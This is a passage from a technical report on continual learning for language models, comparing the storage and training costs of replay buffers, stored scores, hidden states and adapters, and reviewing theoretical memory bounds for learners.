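Researchers disagree about how much this reduces accuracy. *Distillation Scaling Laws* found that keeping 128 scores raised the loss on held-out text by 0.11. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* found no drop on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, even with 15 scores per position. Both studied distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, so neither result directly settles the question for replay.

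**Keeping the hidden state.** A hidden state is the vector of numbers that a layer of the model produces at one position. The model computes its scores by multiplying the final hidden state by a fixed output matrix, so that vector determines all of them. For Qwen3-8B, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, give these sizes per position:

| Stored at each position | Bytes | Recovers all scores? |
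|---|---|---|
| All 151,936 scores | 303,872 | Yes |
| Top 256 scores | 1,536 | No |
| Final hidden state, 4,096 numbers | 8,192 | Yes |

Researchers trained a small model for 200 steps against stored hidden states, and at every step the loss was identical to the loss with the large model running alongside. They also proved that a list of top scores determines the remaining scores only if it contains at least one more score than the hidden state has numbers. For Qwen3-8B, that means 4,097 scores, which take about 24.6 KB per position, three times as much as the hidden state.

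Recovering the scores requires the output matrix the model had when the owner recorded the states. This matrix takes no extra storage if later fine-tuning leaves it unchanged, as when the owner attaches adapters only to the inner layers.

At width 4,096, the hidden states of a 500-token example take up 4.1 MB, so those of 100 examples take up 410 MB. That is a thirtieth of the space needed for full scores, but about 2,000 times the space needed for the text.

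To limit forgetting, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, store the hidden states of one layer of Gemma-2 9B for 200 training sequences per task. They measured about 1.4 GB of storage per task, or 11 GB for the eight TRACE tasks. Each token's hidden state has 3,584 values at two bytes each, or 7,168 bytes, so 1.4 GB corresponds to about 980 tokens per sequence. The token IDs for the same 200 sequences take up only 0.8 MB.

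### Adapters and copies of the model

Methods that train a new LoRA adapter for each task have to store the adapters. For a square weight matrix with d rows and columns, an adapter of rank r has 2 × d × r numbers. With d = 4,096, r = 16 and adapters on four attention matrices in each of 32 layers, that gives

$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 16 \times 4 \times 32 \approx 16.8 \text{ million numbers}$$

At 16 bits per parameter, the adapter takes up 34 MB, as much as about 16,800 text examples. An adapter library therefore takes less space than a text buffer only if the buffer would hold more than about 16,800 examples per task.

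An old adapter can also supply the predictions for a KL penalty, because the owner can load it and run the old model again on any example. The 34 MB adapter takes up as much space as the hidden states of eight examples or the top-256 lists of 44 examples. For larger buffers, keeping the adapter saves storage but requires an extra pass through the model during training. A full copy of the old model can do the same but takes up much more storage. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), which used replay to keep a model's solutions varied during reinforcement learning, estimated that its largest buffer took up 444 KB on average. A separate reference model would have taken up 0.99 to 6.17 GB, at least 2,200 times as much.

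In *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared example buffers with adapter libraries. For 15 tasks, a buffer with 100 examples per task took up about 3 MB, while a library of 15 adapters took up about 130 MB. The 3 MB figure agrees with the calculation above.

The 130 MB comes to 8.7 MB per adapter, much less than 34 MB. This matches the expected adapter size for the smaller of their two main models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers of width 896. Its key and value matrices have only 128 outputs each, so a rank-16 adapter on the four attention matrices has about 2.2 million numbers, or 8.7 MB at 32 bits each. The same calculation for their seven-billion-weight model gives about 40 MB per adapter and 600 MB for 15 tasks. The text buffer would stay at 3 MB because its size does not depend on the model, so the adapters would take about 200 times as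 much storage as the buffer, up from about 43 times.

The 3 MB covers only ordinary replay. For each past task, Meng and colleagues' own method also stores a snapshot of the adapter, used for a KL penalty, and a record of the gradient, used to decide which old tasks to replay. On the small model, the snapshot adds 8.7 MB and the gradient record about 3.1 MB if stored in full at 32 bits. That makes about 12 MB per task and 180 MB for 15 tasks, which is more than the adapter library.

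Adapters can also be much larger than 34 MB. In Ning and colleagues' tests, O-LoRA used rank 32 on all the linear layers of Gemma-2 9B, and each task added 0.45 GB at 32 bits, or about 225 MB at 16 bits.

Elastic weight consolidation stores the old value and an importance score for each trainable weight. Ning and colleagues trained adapters of rank 256, with 864 million weights in total. At 8 bytes per weight, their formula predicts 6.9 GB per task, and they measured 6.5 GB. For a 27-billion-weight model with all weights trainable, the formula gives 216 GB. Storage doesn't have to grow with T, because the importance scores of successive tasks can be merged into one set, as Ning and colleagues did.

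Ning and colleagues also tested a variant of their method that stores no examples or hidden states, only 49,152 numbers per task. These numbers indicate which features of the model's hidden states the task uses, and they take up 197 KB, almost exactly as much as 100 text examples. Computing them requires a separate network of 352 million weights, or 0.7 GB at 16 bits per weight. That network does not grow with T, but it takes up as much space as the text buffers of 3,500 tasks.

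### When storage runs out

The next table compares these forms of memory for a model with width 4,096, 32 layers and eight billion weights. Rows 1, 3, 4 and 5 are based on 100 examples of 500 tokens per task.

| Kept for each past task | Per task | 15 tasks | 10,000 tasks | Tasks that fill a 1 TB drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.2 MB | 3 MB | 2 GB | 5,000,000 |
| Rank-16 adapter | 34 MB | 0.5 GB | 336 GB | 30,000 |
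| Top 256 scores | 77 MB | 1.2 GB | 768 GB | 13,000 |
| Final hidden states | 410 MB | 6.1 GB | 4.1 TB | 2,400 |
| All scores | 12.8 GB | 192 GB | 128 TB | 78 |
| Copy of the model | 16 GB | 240 GB | 160 TB | 62 |

On a server or laptop with a 1 TB drive, storing full scores or model copies becomes impractical within a few dozen tasks, and storing hidden states within a few thousand. Adapters for tens of thousands of tasks would fit, which is more tasks than researchers have tested in any stream. A phone with 1 GB free could hold text for 5,000 tasks, adapters for 29 or hidden states for two, but not the full scores for one.

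Longer examples increase the storage in every row except the adapter and the model copy. If each example were a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens, 100 of them would take up 4 MB as text, still much less than the adapter. Their hidden states would take up 8.2 GB.

Some methods are also limited by GPU memory, which is much scarcer than disk space, because they need their stored data there. Replay needs only the current batch in GPU memory. Loading 32 text examples takes 64 KB, and the four stored sequences that Ning and colleagues replay at each step take about 28 MB with their hidden states. By contrast, O-LoRA has to go through the adapters of all earlier tasks to keep the new one orthogonal to them, according to *CL-VISTA* (2026), a benchmark for models that process video. RegLoRA, another method in that benchmark, loads the most important weights from every earlier task.

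Ning and colleagues needed about 30 GB of GPU memory to fine-tune Gemma-2 9B without protection against forgetting. On an 80 GB GPU, that leaves 50 GB, enough for about 1,500 adapters of 34 MB or 220 of 225 MB. Keeping the stored data in the computer's main memory avoids this limit but slows training. When Ning and colleagues did this with the 6.5 GB that elastic weight consolidation stores, each training step took 5.4 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for unprotected training.

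The usual argument for very tight storage budgets is that small devices have limited storage. *MIITA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) limited what a method keeps between tasks, apart from the model, to 1% of the training stream's size in bytes. On a stream of 15 instruction-following tasks, Scialom and colleagues' replay method scored 30.4 with the 600-million-weight Qwen3-0.6B, slightly below plain LoRA fine-tuning at 31.2. With the four-billion-weight version, it scored 42.7, compared with 34.2 for plain fine-tuning. Replay improved substantially as the budget grew, and the replay method FOREVER was the best method when memory was practically unlimited.

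These results show that replay can fail when the buffer is tiny and the model is small, but few real devices would impose such a limit. If each of the 15 tasks had 5,000 examples of 2 KB, the whole stream would take 150 MB and the budget would be 1.5 MB. The weights of Qwen3-0.6B take about 1.2 GB at 16 bits, so a device with room for the model could probably store all the training text too.

Storage can become expensive even with few tasks per customer if a company maintains a separate task stream for each one. For a million customers with 15 tasks each, text buffers would need 3 TB, which fits on a single drive. Rank-16 adapters would need about 500 TB, and hidden states about 6,000 TB.

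## Which costs more, storing past examples or training on them again?

Training on past examples costs far more than storing them. At recent prices, one training pass over a text example costs about as much as storing it for several centuries. The price of storage is therefore not a good reason to keep few examples or none, though privacy law, licences and small devices can still force an owner to do so.

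### The argument from image models

Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) argued in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* that training image classifiers costs far more than storing their data. Google charged 2 cents per GB per month for storage, so keeping all of CLEAR, an image benchmark for continual learning, cost at most 6 cents a month. One training run on CLEAR, with about 300,000 updates, cost around $100 on an A100 GPU rented at $3 an hour, enough to pay for about 140 years of storage.

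The results are similar for other image datasets. Storing ImageNet, a standard set of 1.2 million labelled images, costs 66 cents a month, while training on it costs about $500. In *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint*, Prabhu, Cai and colleagues (2023) estimated that the disk space for a set of 39 million photographs cost $350 million in 1987 and $83 in 2017. Training on that set cost over $2,000.

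In *Continual Learning: Applications and the Road Forward*, Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023) examined 77 papers from four conferences held in 2022 and 2023. All but three limited the number of stored examples, but more than half did not mention computational cost.

Prabhu and colleagues reversed these conditions, letting every method store all past images but fixing the amount of computing at each step. They started from ResNet-50, an image network already trained on ImageNet, and added 1.2 million images from 1,000 new classes in 20 steps. Each step allowed 400 updates on batches of 1,500 images. At the fifth step, that was enough to revisit 40% of the images seen so far.

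Methods that needed extra computation got fewer updates. Distillation, which works like a KL penalty, needs an extra pass through a network, so it got 267 updates instead of 400. Methods that first analyse the stored images to pick the most useful ones got 200.

In tests by Prabhu and colleagues that took over 1,500 GPU-hours, no method consistently beat a baseline that drew its batches at random from everything stored. Drawing equally from every class gained 2.5 points over uniform sampling on one stream and made little difference on the others, so the later comparisons used it as the baseline. The best distillation methods were about one point behind the baseline on the two ImageNet streams. On a stream of landmark photographs, distillation reached 26.4% accuracy, compared with 35.7% for the baseline. The baseline also won when the landmark stream was divided into 50 or 200 steps with the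 same total computing.

This result depends on scarce compute and plentiful storage. On the landmark stream, distillation trailed by 11.4 points with 40 updates per step, but by 3.9 with 400. *Forget Forgetting* shows the effect of storage in tests on 100 image classes. With 4% of past data stored, plain replay reached 48.6% and WA, which corrects the classifier's bias towards recent classes, reached 61.3%. With 80% stored, replay reached 75.7% and WA 73.8%.

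### Prices and tests for language models

For text, the gap between the two costs is even wider. Chen, Zhu and colleagues needed 32 H100 GPU-hours to fine-tune one model on the eight TRACE tasks. At the price of $2.00 per GPU-hour given in *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026), the run would cost $64. The model trained on each task's 5,000 examples three to seven times, for a total of 200,000 passes over single examples, so each pass would cost about $0.0003.

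Storing a 2 KB example costs $0.00000004 a month at the 2023 price of 2 cents per GB. One training pass on it costs as much as storing it for about 670 years. That would fall to about 170 years for examples four times as long, or about 70 years for a small model that costs a tenth as much to train.

These are small sums for a single model and eight tasks. Training costs become a problem with many tasks, large models or many customers who each need their own model.

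Tests on language models only partly support the finding that random sampling is hard to beat. Smith, Valkov and colleagues, in *Adaptive Memory Replay for Continual Learning*, trained LoRA adapters for LLaMA, a model with seven billion weights, on five text datasets in turn. All past data stayed available, and half of each batch came from it. Their method works as follows:

1. At each update, run the model on a few stored examples from every old task and estimate how much the loss on that task has risen.
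2. Draw replay examples mostly from the tasks where it has risen most.
3. Drop the same number of new examples from the batch, so that the batch stays the same size.

Smith and colleagues reported the final loss on a scale where 0% is the loss after retraining on all the data at each task and 100% is the original model's loss. The final loss was 138% without replay, worse than before any fine-tuning, and 44% with uniform replay. The adaptive method reached 15% in slightly less training time than uniform replay, because they cut its number of updates to make up for the time spent on extra measurements.

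Prabhu and colleagues' selection methods had to examine many individual images, which used up half their updates. Smith and colleagues needed only a rough estimate for each of a few tasks, so selection took little computing. Their test covers just one stream of language data, but it suggests that selecting examples can be worthwhile if it takes little computing.

A larger buffer usually means more training. In the image experiments of *Forget Forgetting*, training time rose in proportion to the amount of stored data. Replay methods took roughly four to nine times as many GPU-hours as plain sequential fine-tuning in *MedCL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical language tasks.

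If a share p of the training examples is old and the model still sees every new example once, training takes 1/(1 − p) times as long as it would without replay. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* gives matching figures for pretraining, with 1.33 times the computing for 25% replay and 2 times for 50%. It concludes that, for large models, extra computing is better used to train a bigger model with 25% replay than to raise the share to 50%.

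### How training costs grow with the number of tasks

Suppose each task has n new examples and the model trains on m stored examples from every earlier task, in a single pass. Learning task k then takes (k − 1) × m replayed examples. Over T tasks, the total is

$$m \times (0 + 1 + 2 + \dots + (T-1)) = m \times \frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

The buffer grows in proportion to the number of tasks, but the total number of replayed examples the model trains on grows with the square of that number. If each task adds 1,000 new examples and replays 100 from each earlier task, the replayed total overtakes the new total after 21 tasks. After 100 tasks, the model has trained on 495,000 replayed examples and 100,000 new ones.

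A fixed replay ratio removes this growth. At 1:2, every task after the first adds 500 replayed examples, however many tasks came before. The owner pays for this by revisiting each old task less often:

| Task being learned | Replayed in total, 100 per old task | Replayed in total, ratio 1:2 | Replayed per old task, ratio 1:2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 6 | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| 11 | 1,000 | 500 | 50 |
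| 51 | 5,000 | 500 | 10 |
| 101 | 10,000 | 500 | 5 |

With a fixed replay ratio, late tasks get much less replay than early ones. In a stream of 100 tasks, the model replays about 2,590 examples of the first task, 350 of the 50th and 53 of the 90th. If it replayed 100 examples of each old task whenever it learned a new one, the figures would be 9,900, 5,000 and 1,000.

The next table converts these totals to dollars at the $0.0003 per pass calculated above ($0.00032 before rounding). The last row gives the cost of retraining on all the data so far whenever a new task arrives.

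| Training schedule | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New examples only | $32 | $320 |
| Replay ratio 1:2 | $48 | $480 |
| 100 examples per old task | $190 | $16,000 |
| Retraining on everything | $1,600 | $160,000 |

Storing every example from all 1,000 tasks would take 2 GB and cost 4 cents a month. On long streams, training with a fixed quota of past examples costs about a tenth as much as full retraining, because it replays a tenth of each old task. Both training costs grow a hundredfold when the stream becomes ten times as long.

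Qiu (2026), in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, compared the two ways of sharing out replay. A model with 1.5 billion weights learned logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following in turn, with a different expert model as the teacher for each. Replay steps trained the model to match its own previous version on stored prompts from old domains. The score is the average over 14 benchmarks, and differences below about 0.46 points are within evaluation noise.

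| Schedule | Replay or recovery steps | All training steps | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0 | 104 | 42.87 |
| 7 steps per stage, shared by all old domains | 28 | 132 | 46.66 |
| 3 steps per old domain | 34 | 138 | 48.12 |
| 7 steps per old domain | 70 | 174 | 48.95 |
| No replay, then recovery from saved models | 35 | 139 | 48.64 |
| Joint training | 0 | 208 | 49.02 |

With a shared budget, logic received 16 replay steps over the whole run and safety received one. Giving every old domain three steps took six more steps in total and raised the score by 1.45 points, so much of the shared budget's lower score came from how it divided the steps. Seven steps per old domain matched joint training but scored 1.19 points lower on the newest domain than the shared budget did.

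On the fifth domain, that schedule used 28 replay steps for 21 steps on new data. Over 20 domains, it would need a total of 1,330 replay steps for about 420 steps on new data.

Storing copies of the model can also reduce training. In Qiu's recovery schedule, the owner saves a copy at the end of every stage. After the last stage, the model trains on prompts from each domain to match the copy that had just learned that domain. This took 35 extra steps and scored about as well as 70 steps of replay. Five copies take up 15 GB at 16 bits per weight and cost 30 cents a month to store.

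In the meantime, however, the model's average on the first nine benchmarks fell from 49.1 to 39.5 while it learned safety without replay. Running a recovery stage after every new domain would avoid this, but the total number of steps would again grow with the square of the number of domains.

Another option is to replay everything, but less often. *Beyond Endpoint Scores* tested this on 24 monthly batches of changed facts from Wikidata. Retraining every month on all batches so far means processing 300 batches in total. Training on new facts each month and revisiting the full history only every six months reduces the total to 84. On the one-billion-weight Llama 3.2, this cut GPU time by a factor of 3.5. As the stream lengthens, the saving approaches a factor of six, but compute still grows quadratically with the number of months.

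The schedule that used less compute was also less accurate. Averaged over the 24 months, it correctly answered 88.5% of questions about the facts learned by then, compared with 97.9% for monthly replay with an adapter of similar total rank. Its accuracy peaked after each full replay and fell between replays, so a test in month 24, just after a full replay, made it look as accurate as monthly replay.

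### When an owner has to keep few examples

Computing is usually a tighter limit than storage, even on phones and robots. Prabhu, Cai and colleagues estimated that enough phone memory to store their 39 million photographs cost $4 million in 2000 and $70 in 2022, while training on that many photographs on a phone was still not feasible. According to Verwimp and colleagues, reading and writing memory can take up to 99% of the energy on the smallest devices. Replay from a large buffer can therefore drain a battery long before the buffer fills the storage.

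Personal data is a stronger reason to limit a buffer. Under Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may keep data that identifies people only for as long as their purpose in processing it requires. The article sets no fixed time limit, and it allows longer storage for public-interest archiving, research and statistics. Article 17 gives people the right, under certain conditions, to have their data erased. Properly anonymised text falls outside the regulation. Contracts can also limit storage, for example if a licence for a news archive requires the customer to destroy its copies when the licence ends.

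*Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* lists privacy as a limit of replay, since organisations with privacy constraints cannot store raw examples. But these constraints rarely lead to the small buffers that researchers study. A hospital that is not allowed to keep patient records cannot keep a random 1% of them either, and one that is allowed to keep them has no legal reason to stop at 1%. Prabhu and colleagues argue that the learning algorithm should not determine which private data to delete.

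They also argue that deleting the examples is not enough, because the model may have memorised them, and cite a 2022 study in which Haim and colleagues reconstructed many training images from a trained network's weights. Verwimp and colleagues add that retraining from scratch might be the only workable way to comply with a court order to remove data, at least until there are reliable ways of editing models.

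Keeping no examples does not guarantee privacy, because training records can sometimes be extracted from a model's weights. Deleting a record from the replay buffer still helps, since a stored record is complete and easy to copy, while extracting one from the weights takes effort and often fails. Deletion also stops later training from reinforcing the record. However, retraining the model without one person's data requires everyone else's data, so an owner who keeps no examples cannot do it.

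Replay also conflicts with deletion requests, because it is meant to stop a model from forgetting. An owner who replays personal data should expect the model to retain it for longer.

### Replay at lower numerical precision

Fitting a model on a small machine often requires quantization, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, a model with eight billion weights takes up 4 GB instead of 16 GB. *When Less is More* (Zhang, Ruia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether quantization changes how much replay a model needs.

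They trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B at each precision, first on eight language understanding datasets, then on GSM8K (school maths problems), and finally on code. At each later stage they mixed in between 0% and 20% of every earlier dataset.

Very small replay buffers helped at all three precisions. Replaying 0.1% of the language data during the maths stage raised language understanding accuracy after that stage from about 45% to 65%. Without replay, the 16-bit model forgot the most, losing roughly 30 points on language understanding by the end. With 20% replay, the 4-bit model finished at 79.0% and the 16-bit model at 77.9%. The 4-bit model also solved about 40% of the final coding problems, twice as many as the 16-bit model.

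Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rounding errors of low precision stop the model from fitting new tasks too closely, but they did not test this explanation directly. They also ran each setting only once, so some of the differences between precisions may be due to chance.

The paper is also inconsistent on the main practical question, how much replay a quantized model needs. Its abstract reports that quantized models need less replay than 16-bit ones, but its conclusion describes heavily quantized models as highly sensitive to buffer size and recommends larger buffers for them in mathematics. The results support using at least a small buffer at any precision, but they don't show whether a 4-bit model needs a larger one.

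The paper recommends replaying 1–2% of the language data, 5–10% of the maths and code data, and up to 20% in some cases. The choice of percentage affects training time more than storage. The eight language datasets hold about 170,000 examples and GSM8K about 7,500. Replaying 1% of the language data adds 1,700 examples to the maths stage and makes it about 1.2 times as long. Replaying 20% adds 34,000 examples and makes it 5.5 times as long, but the stored text would take less than 70 MB even at 2 KB per example.

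## Must memory grow with the number of tasks in principle?

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022) proved in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* that, for some families of tasks, memory has to grow in proportion to the number of tasks if the learner sees each task only once. They also showed that most of this growth disappears if the learner can go through the tasks several times. Their proof uses tasks that give no information about each other, and it counts the model's own weights as memory, so it doesn't show that a language model needs a growing replay buffer.

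### The lower bound

The theorem is about learners that give each data point one of two labels, 0 or 1. It depends on four numbers:

- k is the number of tasks.
- b is the number of bits it takes to write down one data point.
- d is the VC dimension of the class of hypotheses, where a hypothesis is a rule that labels every point. It is the size of the largest set of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "1 above some threshold, 0 below it" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule gives the smaller of two numbers a 1 and the larger a 0.
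- ε is the largest error rate allowed on any task.

One hypothesis in the class labels all the tasks perfectly. The learner can draw any number of examples from the current task, but it carries only m bits from one task to the next. After the last task, it must produce its labelling rule from those m bits alone. With 99% probability, the rule's error rate must be at most ε on every task.

About d/ε examples are enough to learn one task. A buffer with that many examples from each task takes about kdb/ε bits, ignoring small factors. Chen and colleagues proved that, for some classes, every learner needs at least a constant fraction of this:

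$$m \ge \text{constant} \times \frac{k\,d\,b}{\varepsilon}$$

For such classes, no method uses much less memory than storing a fixed number of examples per task. With k = 100 tasks, d = 10 and ε = 0.01, that number is 1,000, or 100,000 examples in total. At 2 KB each, they take up 200 MB.

The final answer is much smaller than that, because one hypothesis from the class fits every task and takes only about db bits to write down. The learner needs more memory because the early tasks do not determine which hypothesis the later ones will require.

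### A game with three players

The proof turns the problem into a game. In the simplest version, with k = 100 and d = 10, there are 100 rows of 10 boxes, and each box contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000.

- Alice knows all 1,000 secrets. Each row is one task, whose examples pair the row's boxes with their secret numbers, all with the label 1.
- Bob has task 101, which covers one row chosen at random. For each box in that row he has 500 numbers that are not the secret, all with the label 0.
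- Charlie gets one box from Bob's row and one number, which is equally likely to be the secret or one of Bob's 500. He has to give its label.

Alice sends one message to Bob, and Bob sends one to Charlie. Alice's message represents the learner's memory after 100 tasks, and Bob's represents its memory after 101. If a learner could succeed with m bits of memory, the players could win with m-bit messages by running the learner and passing on its memory.

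Alice doesn't know which row Bob has, and her secrets are independent of each other. If her message is much shorter than 1,000 bits, it holds far less than one bit about the average secret. Bob then has almost no idea which number is the secret, so he has to describe his 500 numbers to Charlie, which also takes on the order of 1,000 bits. So one of the two messages must be about kd bits long, where kd is the number of boxes.

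Before task 101, the rule "everything is 1" made no errors. The secrets mattered only once Bob's examples arrived, after Alice's tasks were gone.

Without Charlie, the game would be easy. Alice could send one rule that fits her tasks, and Bob could label everything correctly by combining it with a lookup table of his own examples. The table could be enormous, though, and it counts as memory because Charlie has to work from Bob's message.

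Getting from kd to kdb/ε takes two more steps. To add the factor b, Chen and colleagues made each secret a line in a grid of points. Drawing the secrets from a larger range of numbers would not be enough, because Alice could divide the numbers into 100 random groups and send only the group of each secret. Charlie would rarely be wrong if he answered 1 for any number in that group, but he cannot recognise a line from such a short hint. To add the factor 1/ε, Chen and colleagues put many rows into each task, so that a learner with a low error rate on the task cannot neglect any row.

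### Several passes over the tasks

Chen and colleagues also designed an algorithm that goes through the whole sequence c times. For any class with VC dimension d, it needs about

$$\left(\frac{k}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2/c} \times d\,b$$

bits, up to factors that depend on c and on logarithms. With k = 100 and ε = 0.01, k/ε is 10,000, so the one-pass bound is of order 10,000 × db. The multi-pass factor is 100 for four passes and 10 for eight. The omitted factors matter at this size, since storing one hypothesis per pass already takes about 8db for eight passes. But with 100 times as many tasks, the one-pass bound would be 100 times as high, while the factor for eight passes would only rise from 10 to 32.

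The algorithm is a form of boosting, which combines several imperfect rules and makes each new one concentrate on the mistakes of the others:

1. Go through the tasks in order with a small training set of fixed size. At each task, replace each stored example with a fresh one from that task, with a probability equal to the task's share of the total weight so far.
2. At the end of the pass, find a hypothesis that fits the training set.
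3. In later passes, multiply an example's weight by a constant for every earlier hypothesis that got it wrong. With eight passes and the numbers above, the constant is about 47.
4. After the last pass, label each point by a majority vote of the c hypotheses.

Step 1 is a weighted version of reservoir sampling. As in replay, the learner trains on a small mixture of examples from all tasks, drawing more from tasks on which it still makes mistakes. Chen and colleagues suggest that periodic replay of past data could be a practical counterpart, but ran no experiments.

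However, replay reuses stored examples, while this algorithm draws new ones from every original task on every pass. The theorem's memory bound excludes the space needed to store those tasks. If an owner keeps them on disk to revisit them, total storage grows with k again and only the working memory stays small. Total storage stays small only if the tasks recur without being stored. Chen and colleagues give the examples of robots and self-driving cars, which may routinely revisit similar environments.

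The majority vote is also essential. A learner that must output a single hypothesis from the class can use c passes to reduce its memory by a factor of at most about c³ (512 for eight passes), so the memory still grows linearly with k. This limit doesn't apply directly to neural networks, which can represent rules outside the class.

When tasks recur at random, a learner may need no buffer. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) analyses linear regression on tasks drawn repeatedly from a pool, where one set of weights solves them all. Its bound on the expected loss on the tasks seen so far shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of learning steps, although the learner keeps only its current weights. The bound doesn't depend on the number of weights, a property that *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) established first. A company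 whose customers send similar requests every month is closer to this setting than to the three-player game.

### What "perfect memory" means

An earlier result is weaker than it sounds. In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) describe each task by the set of weight settings that meet some standard on it, such as a loss below a threshold. They call a learner optimal if, after each task, its weights are in the sets of all tasks so far.

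The two-weight model from earlier shows why this takes memory. Every setting with w₁ = 0 solves its old task, so the solutions form a line. The next task might require w₂ = 1 or w₂ = −5. A learner that stores only its current point, (0, 0), has no record that it can change w₂ freely but must keep w₁ at 0. Knoblauch and colleagues call two settings equivalent if no possible task can tell them apart. They say a learner has perfect memory if it can reconstruct at least one setting from every group of equivalent settings that past tasks have not ruled out. They prove that an optimal learner needs perfect memory if, among other conditions, the possible tasks are varied enough to single out any such group.

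Perfect memory doesn't require keeping all the data. In the two-weight model, storing one example or the equation w₁ = 0 is enough. According to Chen and colleagues, the result amounts to a lower bound of order db bits for learners that output a hypothesis from the class. This bound is about the size of one hypothesis and doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

The title's other claim, that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, concerns computing time. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that the claim holds even for linear models with a cap on the prediction error. But a learner that has kept its examples can write that problem as linear inequalities, which linear programming can solve in polynomial time. Their example is therefore a poor reason to think that retraining on stored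 data is intractable.

Their explanation of why replay tends to beat penalties on weight changes is more convincing. Stored examples let the learner estimate which weight settings work for the old tasks. A penalty instead assumes that these settings form a particular shape around the old weights, and this assumption is often badly wrong, especially after many tasks.

### When memory can stay bounded

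Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, analyse a learner that keeps every solution to the tasks seen so far, assuming that some setting of the weights solves all the tasks. For linear regression, it stores one solution and the directions in which the weights can still move without affecting past tasks. In the two-weight model, it stores the point (0, 0) and the direction (0, 1) after the old task, and only the point (0, 1) after the new task. A new task can reduce the number of directions but never increase it, so storage never grows.

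A bounded list can still be far too long to store. In a linear model with 16.8 million weights, as many as the rank-16 adapter discussed earlier, the list would start with 16.8 million directions, each as large as the adapter (34 MB). The learner could instead store the directions that past tasks have already fixed, but that list grows until no direction is free. If no setting of the weights solves all the tasks, this learner also stays with the solutions to the first task and may never learn the second.

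Peng and colleagues also study matrix factorisation, where the learner looks for a small set of patterns that can be combined to produce all the data. The learner adds parameters only when a task contains a pattern that earlier tasks lacked, so memory grows with the amount of new content rather than the number of tasks.

A similar result holds for logistic regression, a simple classifier that works on a fixed list of features for each input. *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2021 proof by Khan and Swaroop that a small set of vectors can exactly replace all past data. The number of vectors equals the rank of the features, which is the number of independent directions in them. With 1,000 features per input, that is at most 1,000 vectors, however many tasks there are.

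Computing the exact memory requires all the past data, so Jung and colleagues estimate it from the previous memory and the new task. On ImageNet split into successive tasks, their method reached 60% accuracy with a memory of 0.3% of the data, compared with 30% for plain replay. With a memory of 2%, it reached 74%, close to the 77.6% of joint training. But the guarantee holds only if the features are fixed, and fine-tuning a language model changes the features that its inner layers compute.

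For ordinary replay, theorists have mostly proved upper limits on the loss. In Peng and colleagues' bound, the excess loss on old tasks is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the quota, so halving it takes about four times as many examples per task. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025) derives a similar square-root rate for the buffer and the new task's data combined. Peng and colleagues' bound is useful only when the quota is much larger than the number of weights, so it can't explain why a few dozen or a few hundred examples per task work for a model with billions of weights.

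He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning*, argue that a larger buffer can do harm. Part of their theory is doubtful, because their formula makes forgetting independent of the number of stored examples in linear models with fewer weights than examples. Suppose a model has one weight, which the old task sets to 0 and the new task to 1. Training on the new task alone ends at 1, while adding an equal number of stored examples pulls the weight to about 0.5 and so reduces forgetting. Their experiment on 20 successive image tasks is better evidence. The error on the newest task was 1.01 without replay and 1.27 with a 50% buffer, which fits the trade-off between old and new tasks in language models.

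### What follows for language models

The lower bound applies to everything the learner carries forward that depends on the tasks, including its weights. If the learner trains a single LoRA adapter throughout the stream, the adapter counts toward this memory but the frozen base model does not. At 1,000 examples of 2 KB per task, the kdb/ε formula reaches the size of a 34 MB adapter at 17 tasks and the size of a fully trainable 16 GB model at 8,000 tasks.

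The theorem guarantees a much smaller minimum than the formula gives. Its proof puts only about 1/(100ε) rows into each task, so all of Alice's secrets could fit in about a hundredth of kdb/ε bits. On these numbers, the theorem could not show that an owner must store anything beyond the adapter until at least 1,700 tasks, or beyond the full model until 800,000. Peng and colleagues put current practice at up to about 1,000 tasks.

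A model with room for all its tasks can still forget them, as the two-weight model did. Goldfarb and Hand (2025) prove in *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model* that a linear model with enough spare weights, trained on two tasks in turn without replay, keeps a low error on the first. Spare weights alone do not protect language models from forgetting, although *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that capacity also affects how much they forget. At these stream lengths, replay therefore usually steers training towards a solution that the weights can already hold.

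Real tasks also have far more in common with each other than Alice's rows do. Summarising meetings and simplifying news both rely on reading and writing skills that the model learned in pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to add what the model could not already do. Chen and colleagues proved that some class of tasks needs memory that grows linearly with the number of tasks, but a stream of ordinary language tasks may not resemble that class.

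Arbitrary facts are much closer to the worst case. Suppose each task teaches the model 100 random ten-digit customer numbers. Each number carries about 33 bits, and because the numbers are independent, no method can store them all in less space. After 10,000 tasks, they take up at least 4 MB, in the weights or outside them. Memory therefore has to grow linearly with the number of tasks, but the minimum is only about 415 bytes per task.

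## How small can the buffer be if its examples are chosen and scheduled well?

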